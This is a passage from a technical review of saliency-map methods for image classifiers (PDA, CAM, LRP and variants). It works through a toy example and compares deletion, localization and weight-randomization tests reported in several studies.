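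The calculation helps most when receptive fields overlap. If an extra layer sums the activations at both positions, the class activation map for A becomes (7, 7) and no longer shows where the edge is. The basic LRP rule traces each sum back to its parts and gives the pixels (8, 0, 2, 4), twice the original LRP map, because the new layer doubles the score.

### Relevance-CAM

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Relevance-CAM*, take the weights of the feature maps from LRP:

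1. Run the network and keep the feature maps of any chosen convolutional layer.
2. Start with the class score S at the chosen class and −S / (N − 1) at each of the other N − 1 classes.
3. Propagate this relevance down to the chosen layer with the z⁺ rule, which ignores negative contributions.
4. Add up the relevance of each feature map over its positions to get its weight.
5. Multiply the feature maps by their weights and add them up.

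The paper calls the rule in step 3 the z-rule, a name that Sarpong and Commey use for the basic rule. The method needs one forward and one backward pass. Lee, Kim and colleagues say in the paper's supplement that Score-CAM is usually more than 500 times slower.

Lee, Kim and colleagues wanted maps of earlier layers, where gradients become noisy. They also argue that a gradient measures how sensitive the score is to a feature map, while relevance measures how much the feature map contributes. But Grad-CAM multiplies its gradient weights by the activations, which already turns sensitivity into contribution on a CAM network. Relevance includes the activations, so multiplying by them again counts their size twice.

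The small classifier shows the effect. With the basic rule and no negative starting relevance, the weights for class A are 5 and 2, and the map is

5·(2, 3) + 2·(2, 0) = (14, 15).

This map is 7 times the Ablation-CAM map and also ranks the right position first. The full procedure gives weights of −2 and 2 and a map of (0, −6), which ranks the left position first. That ranking is correct for A compared with B, but the right position contributes 3 points to both scores, so it is not evidence against A. The values of a Relevance-CAM map can rank positions but are not shares of the score.

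Lee, Kim and colleagues tested the maps on 2,000 ImageNet images that the networks classified correctly. They kept only the half of the pixels with the highest values and measured the average percentage drop in the class probability (lower is better), counting any rise as 0.

| Network and layer | Grad-CAM | Score-CAM | Relevance-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, early layer | 74.91 | 56.59 | 39.02 |
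| ResNet-50, last convolutional layer | 23.13 | 21.89 | 21.53 |
| VGG-16, third pooling layer | 85.43 | 76.11 | 72.25 |
| VGG-16, last pooling layer | 23.15 | 21.22 | 22.42 |

Relevance-CAM did clearly better in the early layer of ResNet-50, but the methods performed similarly at the end of both networks. The similar results at the end of ResNet-50 fit the theory, since Grad-CAM already divides the score correctly there, apart from clipping.

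In a picture of a zebra and an elephant, Relevance-CAM separated the animals even in the first layer of ResNet-50. The researchers conclude that shallow layers can extract class-specific information. But a filter that responds to stripes of any kind would be enough to produce this result, because relevance from the later layers sets the filter's weight.

### PDA and LRP in a linear model

For a linear score S = Σ w_i x_i + b, LRP gives pixel i a relevance of w_i x_i if none of the bias is redistributed to the pixels. Replacing the pixel with 0 lowers the score by the same amount. If PDA compares scores and replaces pixel i with values that average m_i, it gives the pixel w_i (x_i − m_i), which is the LRP value minus the pixel's expected contribution, w_i m_i. The LRP values add up to the score minus the bias, and the PDA values add up to the score minus the score of the average image.

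*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) derives the same expressions for a fixed fill and for marginal sampling. With conditional sampling, the result depends on whether a method reveals a feature alone or removes it from the full input. For example, suppose S = x1 + x2, the two features are always equal, their average is 1, and the input is (3, 3). Revealing x1 alone raises the expected value of S from 2 to 6, but removing x1 from the full input leaves it at 6, because x2 determines x1.

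| Calculation | Value of each feature |
|---|---|
| LRP, or removal with a zero fill | 3 |
| PDA with marginal sampling | 2 |
| PDA with conditional sampling | 0 |
| Revealing the feature first, with conditional sampling | 4 |

Every row uses the same model, a simple sum. Conditional PDA gives 0 because the remaining feature determines the missing one. Revealing a feature first gives 4 because it also reveals its partner, which raises the expected score from 2 to 6. Fumagalli and colleagues measure this increase as the feature's main effect.

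### When a removal switches a filter on

In a network with ReLUs, LRP and removal with a zero fill can disagree. For class A in the small classifier, LRP assigns the four pixels relevances of (4, 0, 1, 2), while setting each pixel to 0 in turn lowers the score by (4, 0, 1, 1). They differ at pixel 4 because setting it to 0 lowers the brightness filter's output by 2 but also creates an edge, which raises the edge filter's output from 0 to 1, so the score falls by only 1.

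LRP misses the effect of an edge filter that switches on only when part of the image is removed, because the filter is inactive in the actual image and receives no relevance. LRP's basic rule in effect treats every ReLU as fixed in its current state, which makes the network a linear model for that one image. The rule agrees with the result of replacing the removed pixels with zeros as long as the replacement does not switch any ReLU on or off.

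The missing point belongs to an interaction between pixels 3 and 4. With brightnesses that are never negative, the right half adds

x3 + max(x3, x4)

to class A's score. When pixel 4 goes dark, pixel 3 takes over as the maximum, so the maximum falls from 2 to 1 instead of to 0. Removing both pixels costs 3 points, and removing them separately costs 1 each, which leaves a joint effect of 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. LRP gives this point to pixel 4, and the Shapley value would split it equally. Both maps would add up to 7, so conservation alone cannot determine how to divide an interaction.

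When a function multiplies two inputs, removing each input in turn counts their interaction twice. For x1·x2 at (1, 1), setting either input to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each input is assigned a value of 1 and the two values add up to 2.

In the preprint *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, Cui and Fan (2026) criticise tests that remove one element at a time for this kind of result. In their example, a couple has a child, and such a test would give the man all the credit because there would be no child without him. The same reasoning would give the woman all the credit. The objection is sound if the values are meant as shares of a total, but if they measure what would be lost without each element, both values are correct.

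### The black pixel

For the score difference S(A) − S(B), LRP gives (4, 0, 0, 0). PDA's weight of evidence for A is (3.88, 3.88, 0, −0.50) bits, so PDA also assigns a positive value to pixel 2, which is black.

Under the basic rule, a pixel with the value 0 can never receive relevance. Its share from any neuron j is

(0 · w_ij / z_j) · R_j = 0,

however large the weight or the neuron's relevance. A nonzero share would have to come from a different propagation rule. PDA can credit pixel 2 because it tries brighter fills, which weaken the edge.

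Changing how the software stores the pixels removes most of this disagreement. Suppose it subtracts 1 from every brightness, so that black is −1 and medium grey is 0. The strip becomes (1, −1, 0, 1). Adding a bias of 2 to the brightness filter corrects for the shift, and the edge filter needs no correction because the shift cancels in a − b. The new network gives every picture the same scores as the old one, but the LRP maps change. If the biases keep their shares of the relevance, the map for the score difference becomes (2, 2, 0, 0).

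PDA's activation differences for the same score difference are (2, 2, 0, −0.67). They average over the brightnesses 0, 1 and 2, whose mean is medium grey, so both methods now measure from the same reference point. The remaining −0.67 comes from the black fill at pixel 4, which switches on the edge filter. The methods disagreed about pixel 2 earlier because their reference points differed, and still disagree about pixel 4 because the network is nonlinear.

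### The maps side by side

The table lists the maps for the strip (2, 0, 1, 2). Each map has either two values, for the left and right positions, or four, for the pixels. The last column explains the score difference, and a dash marks methods for which subtracting the two class maps would not explain it.

| Method | Class A | Class B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM, or basic LRP at the last convolutional layer | (4, 3) | (0, 3) | (4, 0) |
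| LRP with α = 1, β = 0 at that layer | (4, 3) | (1.2, 1.8) | (2.8, 1.2) |
| Score-CAM | (2, 0.81) | (2, 2.86) | – |
| Ablation-CAM | (2, 2.14) | (2, 5) | – |
| Relevance-CAM | (0, −6) | (0, 2.57) | – |
| CAM, enlarged with its total kept | (2, 2, 1.5, 1.5) | (0, 0, 1.5, 1.5) | (2, 2, 0, 0) |
| Gradient | (2, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 2, 1, 1) | (2, −2, 0, 0) |
| LRP, basic rule | (4, 0, 1, 2) | (0, 0, 1, 2) | (4, 0, 0, 0) |
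| LRP, α = 1, β = 0 | (4, 0, 1, 2) | (1.2, 0, 0.6, 1.2) | (2.8, 0, 0.4, 0.8) |
| LRP, basic rule with z^B at the pixels | (3, 1, 1, 2) | (1, −1, 1, 2) | (2, 2, 0, 0) |
| LRP, basic rule with black stored as −1 | (2, 0, 0, 1) | (0, −2, 0, 1) | (2, 2, 0, 0) |
| Removal with a black fill | (4, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 3) | (4, 0, 0, −2) |
| PDA, class score | (2, 0, 0, 0.67) | (0, −2, 0, 1.33) | (2, 2, 0, −0.67) |
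| PDA, weight of evidence in bits | (3.88, 3.88, 0, −0.50) | (−3.88, −3.88, 0, 0.50) | – |

With only two classes, the odds of A already compare A with B, so weight of evidence has no separate entry for the difference. The enlarged CAM map assigns pixels 1 and 2 equal credit for the difference, as PDA does, but only because it copies the same value to both.

### The reference point

Cui and Fan argue that every map explains the difference between the output for the actual input and the output for a baseline input. They show that gradient times input implicitly uses a baseline of all zeros. Gradient times input is the one-step version of Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight path from the baseline to the image and multiplies that average by the change in each input.

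On a ReLU network without biases, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline needs only one step. Dimming the whole image by some factor scales every activation by the same factor, so no ReLU turns on or off before the image is fully black, and the gradient stays constant. The basic LRP map (4, 0, 1, 2) is therefore also the exact Integrated Gradients map. This can fail when the network has biases. Cui and Fan use the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2, the gradient is 0, so gradient times input assigns nothing to x.

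A map computed at an inner layer uses all-zero feature maps as its baseline. Cui and Fan, criticising a method for object detectors, point out that these features may not correspond to any clear input image, and the same reasoning applies to CAM. In the small classifier, a black strip produces feature maps of 0, but a black picture may well activate some filters in a trained network with biases.

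In CAM, a simple fix is to subtract the class activation map of a chosen baseline image. Because the score is a weighted sum of the activations, the values in the resulting map add up exactly to the difference between the two images' scores. A uniform grey strip (1, 1, 1, 1) has the map (2, 2) for both classes. Subtracting it gives (2, 1) for A and (−2, 1) for B. The left position, which had a value of 0 for B, now counts against B because it contains an edge that the grey strip lacks.

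Researchers disagree about the best baseline. Cui and Fan allow any image as the baseline but consider a black one closest to how people and models perceive pictures. Sarpong and Commey call the zero baseline "almost always wrong" for images and prefer a blurred or average image, since black pixels can themselves be features. Pixel 2 supports their objection. A zero baseline is also average colour rather than black if preprocessing subtracts the average colour of the training images.

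### Five choices behind a map

Sarpong and Commey classify attribution methods by five choices. The value function defines when a feature counts as absent, and the reference is what the method compares the input with. The path is the route between the input and the reference. The perturbation distribution determines which altered inputs the method tries, and the conservation rule determines which quantity the method passes back through the network. The table applies these choices to PDA, CAM and LRP and adds three practical properties.

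| Choice or property | PDA | CAM | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value function | Average prediction over the fills | None | None |
| Reference | The distribution of fills | Feature maps of 0 | Inputs of 0 under the basic rule |
| Path | None | None | None |
| Perturbation distribution | Marginal or conditional sampling | None | None |
| Conservation rule | None | Splits the class score over positions | Splits the class score in every layer |
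| Access to the network | Inputs and outputs | Last feature maps and final weights | All layers |
| Sign | Positive and negative | Positive and negative before clipping | Positive and negative, but not with α = 1, β = 0 |
| Resolution | Pixels, blurred by the patch size | Last convolutional layer | Pixels |

The entries for LRP depend on which rules are used. For example, the z^B rule uses the lowest and highest possible pixel values as references, and the epsilon rule does not conserve the full score.

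Sarpong and Commey conclude that a disagreement between two methods is evidence about the model only to the extent that the methods share the same choices. They recommend first checking that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same parts, then comparing the value functions and baselines and measuring any sampling error. In the small classifier, these checks would show that the methods disagree about pixel 2 because of the baseline, while the effect at pixel 4 would remain a finding about the network.

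### How close PDA is to the other two

Zintgraf and colleagues say that CAM and LRP are less closely related to PDA than "the two papers" they mentioned before, but don't specify which two. They had just discussed gradient maps, the work of Zeiler and Fergus, and a method that compares activations with reference values. They probably meant the first two, since they go on to describe Zeiler and Fergus's occlusion experiment as a similar idea.

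The remark is clearly right about occlusion, which is PDA with a single fixed fill. Gradient maps resemble PDA in procedure, because both measure how the output responds to a change in the input, but LRP's values can be closer to PDA's. In a linear model, the gradient is w_i for every image, while LRP gives w_i x_i and PDA gives w_i (x_i − m_i). For the score difference in the small classifier, the gradient at pixel 2 is −2, although the pixel's actual darkness supports A. PDA gives the pixel a value of 2, as does LRP with medium grey as the reference.

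CAM is further from PDA, since it alters nothing and works at a different layer. But the two can give the same values if the removed patch is large enough. Blackening the left half of the small classifier's strip lowers A's score by 4, and blackening the right half lowers it by 3, which matches the class activation map (4, 3). For B, the drops are 0 and 3, which also match CAM. The values agree because the classifier's receptive fields do not overlap and blackening one sets all the activations at its position to 0. In VGG-16, the receptive fields overlap so widely that blackening one would also change the activations at most other positions.

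## Testing the maps

A map of the small classifier can be checked by hand, but researchers rely on tests for networks with millions of weights. A deletion test removes the parts of the image that a map ranks highest and measures how far the network's output falls. A localization test checks whether the map's high values lie on the labelled object. A randomization test checks whether randomizing the network's weights changes the map.

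### How a deletion test works

Bach and colleagues tested LRP maps by flipping single black or white pixels. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the idea to patches of colour photographs. Their procedure is:

1. Divide the image into patches and rank them by their values in the map.
2. Replace the highest-ranked patch with a fill, run the network and record the output.
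3. Replace the next patch as well, and continue for L steps.
4. Average the drop in the output over all steps and all images.

If f is the output and x_k is the image after k replacements, the result for one image is

(1 / (L + 1)) Σ [f(x) − f(x_k)],

where k runs from 0 to L. Samek and colleagues call this the area over the perturbation curve. A large area means that the output fell early, so the map ranked influential patches first.

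The table shows the test applied to two maps of the strip (2, 0, 1, 2), with single pixels as patches and a black fill. It lists the output for the intact strip and after each of the four removals.

| Map and order of removal | Class score S(A) | Area | Probability p(A) | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, basic rule: pixels 1, 4, 3, 2 | 7, 3, 2, 0, 0 | 4.6 | 0.982, 0.500, 0.881, 0.500, 0.500 | 0.31 |
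| PDA, weight of evidence: pixels 1, 2, 3, 4 | 7, 3, 3, 2, 0 | 4.0 | 0.982, 0.500, 0.500, 0.500, 0.500 | 0.39 |

Each map does better when the test measures the output that the map explains, which is the class score for LRP and the probability for PDA. Blackening pixel 4 second, as in the LRP order, creates a new edge and pushes the probability back up to 0.881.

PDA gives pixels 1 and 2 the same value, so their order is arbitrary. If the test removed pixel 2 first, PDA's area for the probability would drop to 0.29, below LRP's. A CAM map has many such ties until interpolation breaks them. The interpolated map for A ranks the pixels 1, 2, 3, 4 and gets the same areas as PDA, so part of CAM's result comes from the interpolation rather than the network.

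Researchers also run the test in reverse, removing the lowest-ranked patches first. If the map is good, the output should then stay high for as long as possible. Many studies subtract the area under one curve from the area under the other, so that a random order scores about 0. An insertion test starts from an empty image and adds the highest-ranked patches first. Good scores are low in some of these versions and high in others, so scores from different papers are easy to misread.

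### Deletion results for LRP

Samek and colleagues compared LRP with two older methods. One uses the absolute size of the gradient. The other, deconvolution, passes a signal back through the network like a gradient but keeps only the positive values at each ReLU. The researchers used 5,040 images each from ImageNet and two collections of scenes, SUN397 and MIT Places. In each image, they replaced 100 patches of 9 × 9 pixels, or 15.7% of the image, with random values. They repeated this ten times to reduce the effect of chance.

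LRP had the largest area on all three datasets, and deconvolution came second. The epsilon rule did slightly better than the rule with α = 2 and β = 1. On SUN397, the gradient maps did worse than a random order. The researchers suspect that the network's gradients are unreliable on images unlike its training data, which came from MIT Places.

Several of these researchers also developed LRP. They argue that the test doesn't favour their method, because it doesn't use conservation and assumes only that a good map ranks relevant regions first. However, the gradient maps had no signs, so evidence against the class could rank as high as evidence for it, which may explain part of the gap. The study also compared the file sizes of the compressed maps, on the assumption that a good map contains little noise. LRP maps had the smallest files, although a blank map would have had an even smaller one.

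Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, compared propagation rules on VGG-16, using 200 photographs from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They ranked patches of 16 × 16 pixels by the sum of their pixels' relevances, then blurred them in rank order, in both directions.

The table includes two more measurements. The share on the animal is the fraction of the map's absolute values that fell inside the labelled animal, measured on 200 pet photographs. The class similarity is the rank correlation between the absolute values of the maps for the network's two highest-scoring classes, measured on another 50 Imagenette photographs. A value of 1 means both maps rank the pixels identically.

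| Propagation rule | Deletion score | Share on the animal | Class similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.053 | 73.6% | 0.76 |
| α = 1, β = 0 | 0.431 | 81.6% | 1.00 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | 0.431 | 85.5% | 1.00 |
| Weights set by each neuron's activation | 0.419 | 78.5% | 1.00 |
| Random map | −0.001 | 57.7% | – |

The basic LRP rule did only slightly better than a random map. Half of its relevance was negative, with signs that alternated from pixel to pixel, so the values largely cancelled out when the researchers summed them within a patch. The network's biases also absorbed 92% of the class score, leaving little to distribute among the pixels.

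The rules with the best deletion scores also produce maps that hardly depend on the class. The test does not penalise this because, if a photograph shows one main object, blurring that object lowers the score of the predicted class, whichever class the map was meant to explain. Gibaru and Nyiri note that their deletion score rewards maps that cover the object. A high score on single-object photographs therefore doesn't show that a map can explain why the network scored one class higher than another.

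The advantage of the positive rule also depends on the network. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer design whose hidden values can be negative, the basic rule and the rule with α = 1 and β = 0 both scored 0.216. Gibaru and Nyiri's rule, which gives positive contributions more weight in more active neurons, scored highest, at 0.249. Gradient times input scored only 0.063. It differs from the basic rule on this network, which uses a smoother activation function than ReLU.

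### Deletion results for transformers

Su and Luo ran the test on a vision transformer by setting its 196 patches to zero one at a time. They compared BiCAM with AG-CAM, attention rollout and an adaptation of LRP to transformers. Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights of all layers to estimate how much of each patch reaches the class token. The table gives their results for ImageNet.

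| Method | Lowest-ranked first (higher is better) | Highest-ranked first (lower is better) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.4739 | 0.2053 | 0.2685 |
| LRP adaptation | 0.5140 | 0.1736 | 0.3404 |
| AG-CAM | 0.5298 | 0.1607 | 0.3691 |
| BiCAM | 0.5478 | 0.1654 | 0.3824 |

BiCAM has the largest difference because it is best at finding the patches that matter least to the network. AG-CAM is slightly better at finding the patches that matter most, so it would have come first in a study that removed only the highest-ranked patches. On VOC and COCO, two datasets of pictures with several objects, BiCAM was best at finding both kinds of patches.

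Su and Luo also found that the best settings for deletion and localization differ. On VOC, using all 12 blocks of the transformer instead of the last 8 raised the deletion score from 0.463 to 0.475 but lowered the overlap with the labelled object from 0.370 to 0.284. They chose the last 8 for better localization.

### How the fill changes the ranking

The fill can change which method wins a deletion test. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) showed this in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, using small images of semiconductor wafers that mark each chip as working or defective. They trained four networks to recognise eight defect patterns and wafers without one, and computed each network's maps with a method suited to its design. They then removed the highest-ranked pixels and measured the area under the probability curve, where lower is better.

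| Network and method | Fill of zeros | Blurred fill |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 0.221 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.700 |
| ResNet18 with added attention, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.681 |

Attention rollout on ViT-Tiny ranked first by a wide margin when pixels were replaced with zeros. When they were blurred instead, it came third and Grad-CAM on the ResNet came first, although the maps and networks were the same.

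Jia and colleagues prefer zeros for this dataset because a zero stands for the empty background around the wafer, so it erases the information about a chip. Blurring mixes in the neighbouring chips and may preserve a compact cluster of defects. If the blurred cluster is still recognisable, a map that marks exactly this cluster gets a poor score. But no training image had a zero in the middle of a wafer, so the probability may fall because the picture is unusual rather than because evidence is missing.

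Another way to reduce this problem is to fill each removed pixel with a noisy average of its neighbours. In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) used both this fill and a constant average colour to test ten methods on the transformer ViT-B/16. With the constant colour, they removed the lowest-ranked pixels first and measured the area under the curve. With the neighbour-based fill, they kept only the top 10% of pixels and measured the remaining probability. Higher is better in both columns.

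| Method | Constant colour, lowest-ranked first | Neighbour-based fill, top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 54.8 | 54.8% |
| C-LRP, another LRP variant | 55.7 | 30.8% |
| Integrated Gradients | 54.0 | 51.0% |
| DAVE, a method for transformers | 61.9 | 56.4% |
| SEAMS, the paper's own method | 68.1 | 74.2% |

The two variants of LRP look equally good in the first test, but AttnLRP does much better in the second. The fill could explain this, but the second test also measures a single point on the curve rather than the whole curve. C-LRP could rank the least important pixels well and still miss the few that matter most.

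### Does a method have to suit the network?

Jia and colleagues asked whether a method is more faithful if it directly uses the values that the network uses to reach its decision. They expected attention rollout to be more faithful than Grad-CAM because rollout uses a transformer's attention weights, while Grad-CAM estimates the importance of feature maps from gradients. They also expected Grad-CAM to suit Swin-Tiny, a transformer that ends in a spatial grid of features, as a convolutional network does.

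The wafer results with a fill of zeros fit this hypothesis. Over 594 samples per network, from three training runs each, rollout on ViT-Tiny had an average area of 0.211, while Grad-CAM had 0.432 on Swin-Tiny, 0.495 on the ResNet and 0.525 on the DenseNet. Rollout did best in eight of the nine classes, even though ViT-Tiny was the least accurate of the four networks.

This comparison changes both the network and the method, so the gap could come from either. To separate them, Jia and colleagues applied RISE to all four networks. RISE covers the image with thousands of random masks and averages them, giving more weight to masks that leave the class probability high. The areas for the four networks then lay between 0.091 and 0.130, which suggests that most of the original gap came from the methods.

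The same experiment weakens the hypothesis in another way. RISE uses only a network's inputs and outputs, yet it did better than every method that Jia and colleagues had chosen to suit the design. It was also much slower, requiring 4,000 forward passes per image. RISE and the deletion test both hide parts of the image and measure the resulting probability, which may give RISE an advantage in this test.

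The results differed on MVTec AD, a dataset of photographs of industrial products, where the networks had to separate defective products from good ones. Attention rollout now had the worst area, 0.770, and Grad-CAM had 0.413 to 0.671. Grad-CAM beat RISE on all three networks that end in a spatial grid, including Swin-Tiny, while RISE beat rollout on ViT-Tiny. The Swin-Tiny result supports the idea that Grad-CAM needs a spatial grid but not necessarily convolutions. The other results show that a method's fit to the network does not reliably predict its deletion score. This second study used only one training run per network, and Jia and colleagues present it as exploratory.

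They conclude that faithfulness, as measured by a deletion test, depends on the combination of network, method and the fill used to replace deleted pixels. The same map could therefore score well with one fill and poorly with another.

*Does Explainability Transfer?* provides broader evidence that the methods' rankings change with the network. It compares 13 methods on eight networks, from ResNet-50 to several types of transformer, using the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs, and ranks the methods on each network by how well they locate the object. The average correlation between two networks' rankings of the methods was 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, a transformer with a simplified form of attention, it was 0.17. A method that does well on a convolutional network may therefore do poorly on a transformer.

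### Why a deletion test resembles PDA

A deletion test removes part of the image and measures the effect on the output, just as PDA and occlusion do. The first step of the test is exactly the same calculation. The output drops by

f(x) − f(x without the highest-ranked patch),

which is the value that occlusion gives this patch if it uses the same patches, fill and output. Since occlusion ranks the patch with the largest drop first, no other map can do better in the first step. The same holds on average for PDA when the test draws its fills in the same way, apart from the effect of averaging over overlapping patches.

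For class A in the small classifier, occlusion with black gives pixel 1 the highest value, while occlusion with brightness 2 gives pixel 2 the highest value. In a deletion test with a black fill, deleting the first map's top pixel lowers the probability of A from 0.982 to 0.5. Deleting the second map's top pixel has no effect, because pixel 2 is already black. The results are reversed in a test with a bright fill. Each map does better in the test that uses its own fill, so neither result is much evidence of which map is better.

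The test removes patches cumulatively, whereas PDA always starts again from the intact image. When the evidence is redundant, a PDA map can therefore describe every single removal correctly and still do badly in the test. For the output max(x1, x2, x3) and the input (1, 1, 0), PDA gives (0, 0, 0), which doesn't rank the features. If the tie happens to be broken in the order 3, 1, 2, the output stays at 1 until the last removal. Shapley values of (0.5, 0.5, 0) put the two important features first, so the output reaches 0 after two removals.

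SEAMS has a similar advantage in the test that keeps only 10% of the pixels. For each image, it searches for a small region that preserves the network's output when other content replaces the rest, which is almost exactly what the test measures. In a separate comparison by Trędowicz and colleagues, a longer search lowered the remaining probability from 79.6% after 50 steps to 73.1% after 500. They explain that a longer search marks fewer pixels and so leaves the order of the others less well defined. The smaller region may be closer to what SEAMS searches for, but it scores lower because the test always keeps 10% of the pixels.

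*Does Explainability Transfer?* also used faithfulness correlation, a measure that doesn't depend on the order in which pixels are removed. It changes a random set of pixels, adds up their values in the map and checks whether larger sums go with larger changes in the output. The researchers did this 20 times per image, with 224 values at a time. The average correlations for all methods and networks lay between −0.072 and 0.085, while the results for single images had a standard deviation of about 0.23. A statistical test found no significant difference between the methods (p = 0.57).

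The maps may still have differed in how faithful they were. Each trial changed less than 0.5% of the picture's values, scattered at random, which may be too little to affect a robust network. The researchers tested only these settings and limit their conclusion to them.

### Localization tests

Localization tests compare a map with an object's hand-labelled location, as in Zhou and colleagues' bounding-box results for CAM. They don't alter the image, so they need no fill for removed pixels. They give higher scores to maps that cover whole objects, and the scores depend heavily on how the test defines a match.

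*Does Explainability Transfer?* used two definitions. The first, the pointing game, counts a hit if the map's highest value lies inside a box around the object. The boxes covered 59% of the image on average, so even a random point usually hit. The second is the share of the map's total value that lies inside the object's exact outline, which covered 18% of the image on average. The table compares the two for Grad-CAM.

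| Network | Highest value inside the box | Share of the map on the object |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| Random point or map | 0.61 | 0.18 |

On Swin-B, Grad-CAM scored perfectly in the pointing game, although about half of its map lay outside the object. Swin-B's final grid has only 7 × 7 positions, so Grad-CAM produces broad patches. In a typical photograph with a large object near the centre, the peak of such a patch falls inside the object's bounding box even if the map follows the object poorly. By the stricter measure, VarGrad, which records how much the gradient varies across noisy copies of the image, matched or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks.

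Grad-CAM fails on EfficientViT-B2 by both measures. That network also ends in a 7 × 7 grid, but its attention lets every position draw on the whole image, which is an extreme form of CAM's receptive field problem. The researchers found that the strength of the final features varied much less across the grid than on Swin-B, and they suggest that the peak of the map therefore no longer marks the object.

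Even the stricter measure does not test which pixels the network used. Suppose a person labels the left half of the small classifier's strip as the object. The enlarged CAM map (4, 4, 3, 3) and the basic LRP map (4, 0, 1, 2) both peak on the left and have 57% of their total there, so they get the same result. Yet only the LRP map shows that pixel 1 supplies the left half's whole contribution to the score.

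Intersection over union, an overlap measure, penalises a map that marks only a small part of the object. Su and Luo rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1 and counted everything above 0.5 as marked. On ImageNet, 91% of what the LRP adaptation marked lay on the object, but it marked only 22% of the object. For BiCAM, the figures were 59% and 93%, so it had the better overlap, 0.54 against 0.20. As in the box tests, though, the smaller region could have been the more faithful one.

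The rescaling also affects methods that produce negative values. It places 0 above the bottom of the scale, so patches with no influence can end up in the marked region. Su and Luo attribute BiCAM's low precision on ImageNet to its negative values. When they scored positive and negative values separately on VOC, the positive values had higher precision than the other methods.

A map can also do well in localization and badly in deletion. In the study by Jia and colleagues, ViT-Tiny's attention maps overlapped most with the labelled product defects (0.244, compared with 0.102 to 0.141 for Grad-CAM on the other networks) but had the worst deletion score. ViT-Tiny may have based its decisions on something other than the defects, or the fill may have distorted the deletion test, and the two scores are not enough to tell which.

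### Scenes and networks with a known answer

Researchers have more control over computer-generated images than over photographs because they decide which objects appear and where. *Does Explainability Transfer?* lists two benchmarks that use such images. CLEVR-XAI tests the localization of gradient and CAM methods. FunnyBirds also covers perturbation methods and measures faithfulness as well as localization.

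Controlling the scene doesn't reveal how the network solved the task. If an object's colour and position both predict the correct answer, for example, the network may use only one of them. The label then shows evidence that would be sufficient, and the map may correctly show something else. A stronger test also controls the network. Taimeskhanov and colleagues used a VGG-16 masked so that one strip of the image could not affect its output, so any value a map gave that strip had to be an error. Such a test can prove that a map is wrong, but a map that leaves the strip blank may still be wrong elsewhere.

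### Scrambling the weights

A randomization test replaces some or all of the trained weights with random ones and recomputes the map. If the map looks the same, it cannot depend on what the network learned in those weights. A related test retrains the network on shuffled labels. Trędowicz and colleagues cite *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) for both tests.

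A simple version of the test swaps the small classifier's final weights for the two classes, so that class A gets (1, −1) and class B gets (1, 1). An edge then counts as evidence against A. The table compares the maps for A before and after the swap. A cosine similarity of −1 means that every value has changed sign.

| Method | Original map for A | Map after the swap | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
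| CAM | (4, 3) | (0, 3) | 0.60 |
| Score-CAM | (2, 0.81) | (2, 2.86) | 0.84 |
| LRP, basic rule | (4, 0, 1, 2) | (0, 0, 1, 2) | 0.49 |
| LRP, α = 1, β = 0 | (4, 0, 1, 2) | (1.2, 0, 0.6, 1.2) | 0.95 |
| PDA, weight of evidence | (3.88, 3.88, 0, −0.50) | (−3.88, −3.88, 0, 0.50) | −1.00 |

The rule with α = 1 and β = 0 comes closest to failing, for the same reason that it gives different classes nearly the same map. Explaining another class and scrambling the last layer both change only the final weights. The rules for which Gibaru and Nyiri measured class similarities of 1.00 on VGG-16 may therefore also fail a randomization test of the last layer.

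The table shows several problems with ranking methods by how much their maps change. CAM and LRP's basic rule divide the score in the same way here, and their similarities differ only because LRP continues to the pixels. PDA's map reverses sign completely. If the test took absolute values first, as many tests do to compare unsigned heatmaps, PDA would get a similarity of 1.00 and seem not to depend on the weights.

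A faithful map may also stay partly the same, because it depends in part on the image and on the parts of the network that were not scrambled. Swapping the final weights does not affect the filters below them, and brightness supports class A both before and after the swap. The right half of the strip contributes 3 points to A's score in both networks, and a faithful map should show this. Under the basic rule, a black pixel also keeps a relevance of 0 whatever the weights are.

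At the other extreme, if a method returned new random numbers each time, its maps would change more than those of any serious method but explain nothing. The test can rule out a method whose maps don't depend on the weights, but it gives no reason to prefer a map that changes a lot to one that changes moderately.

A similar check varies the image instead of the network. In the wafer study, Grad-CAM on the ResNet highlighted nearly the same corner for all nine classes. Its maps had an average correlation of only 0.04 with the defective chips, compared with 0.32 for attention rollout. A stability test adds a little noise or a slight rotation to the image and gives high scores to maps that barely change, so a map that ignores the image can still do well. On the DenseNet, Grad-CAM had a typical stability of about 0.99 out of 1, but its correlation with the defects was 0.02.

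### Comparing PDA, CAM and LRP directly

A direct comparison of the three methods would have to use the same network, images, output and fill. Seo and colleagues included PDA, LRP and Grad-CAM in their comparison, but they measured only how well the maps matched an object's shape.

*Does Explainability Transfer?* comes closer to comparing all three methods. It tests Grad-CAM, AttnLRP and occlusion, a simpler relative of PDA, on one network, ViT-B/16. The faithfulness estimate in the table measures how well a map's values match the changes in the output as the test covers more of the image.

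| Test on ViT-B/16 | Grad-CAM | AttnLRP | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
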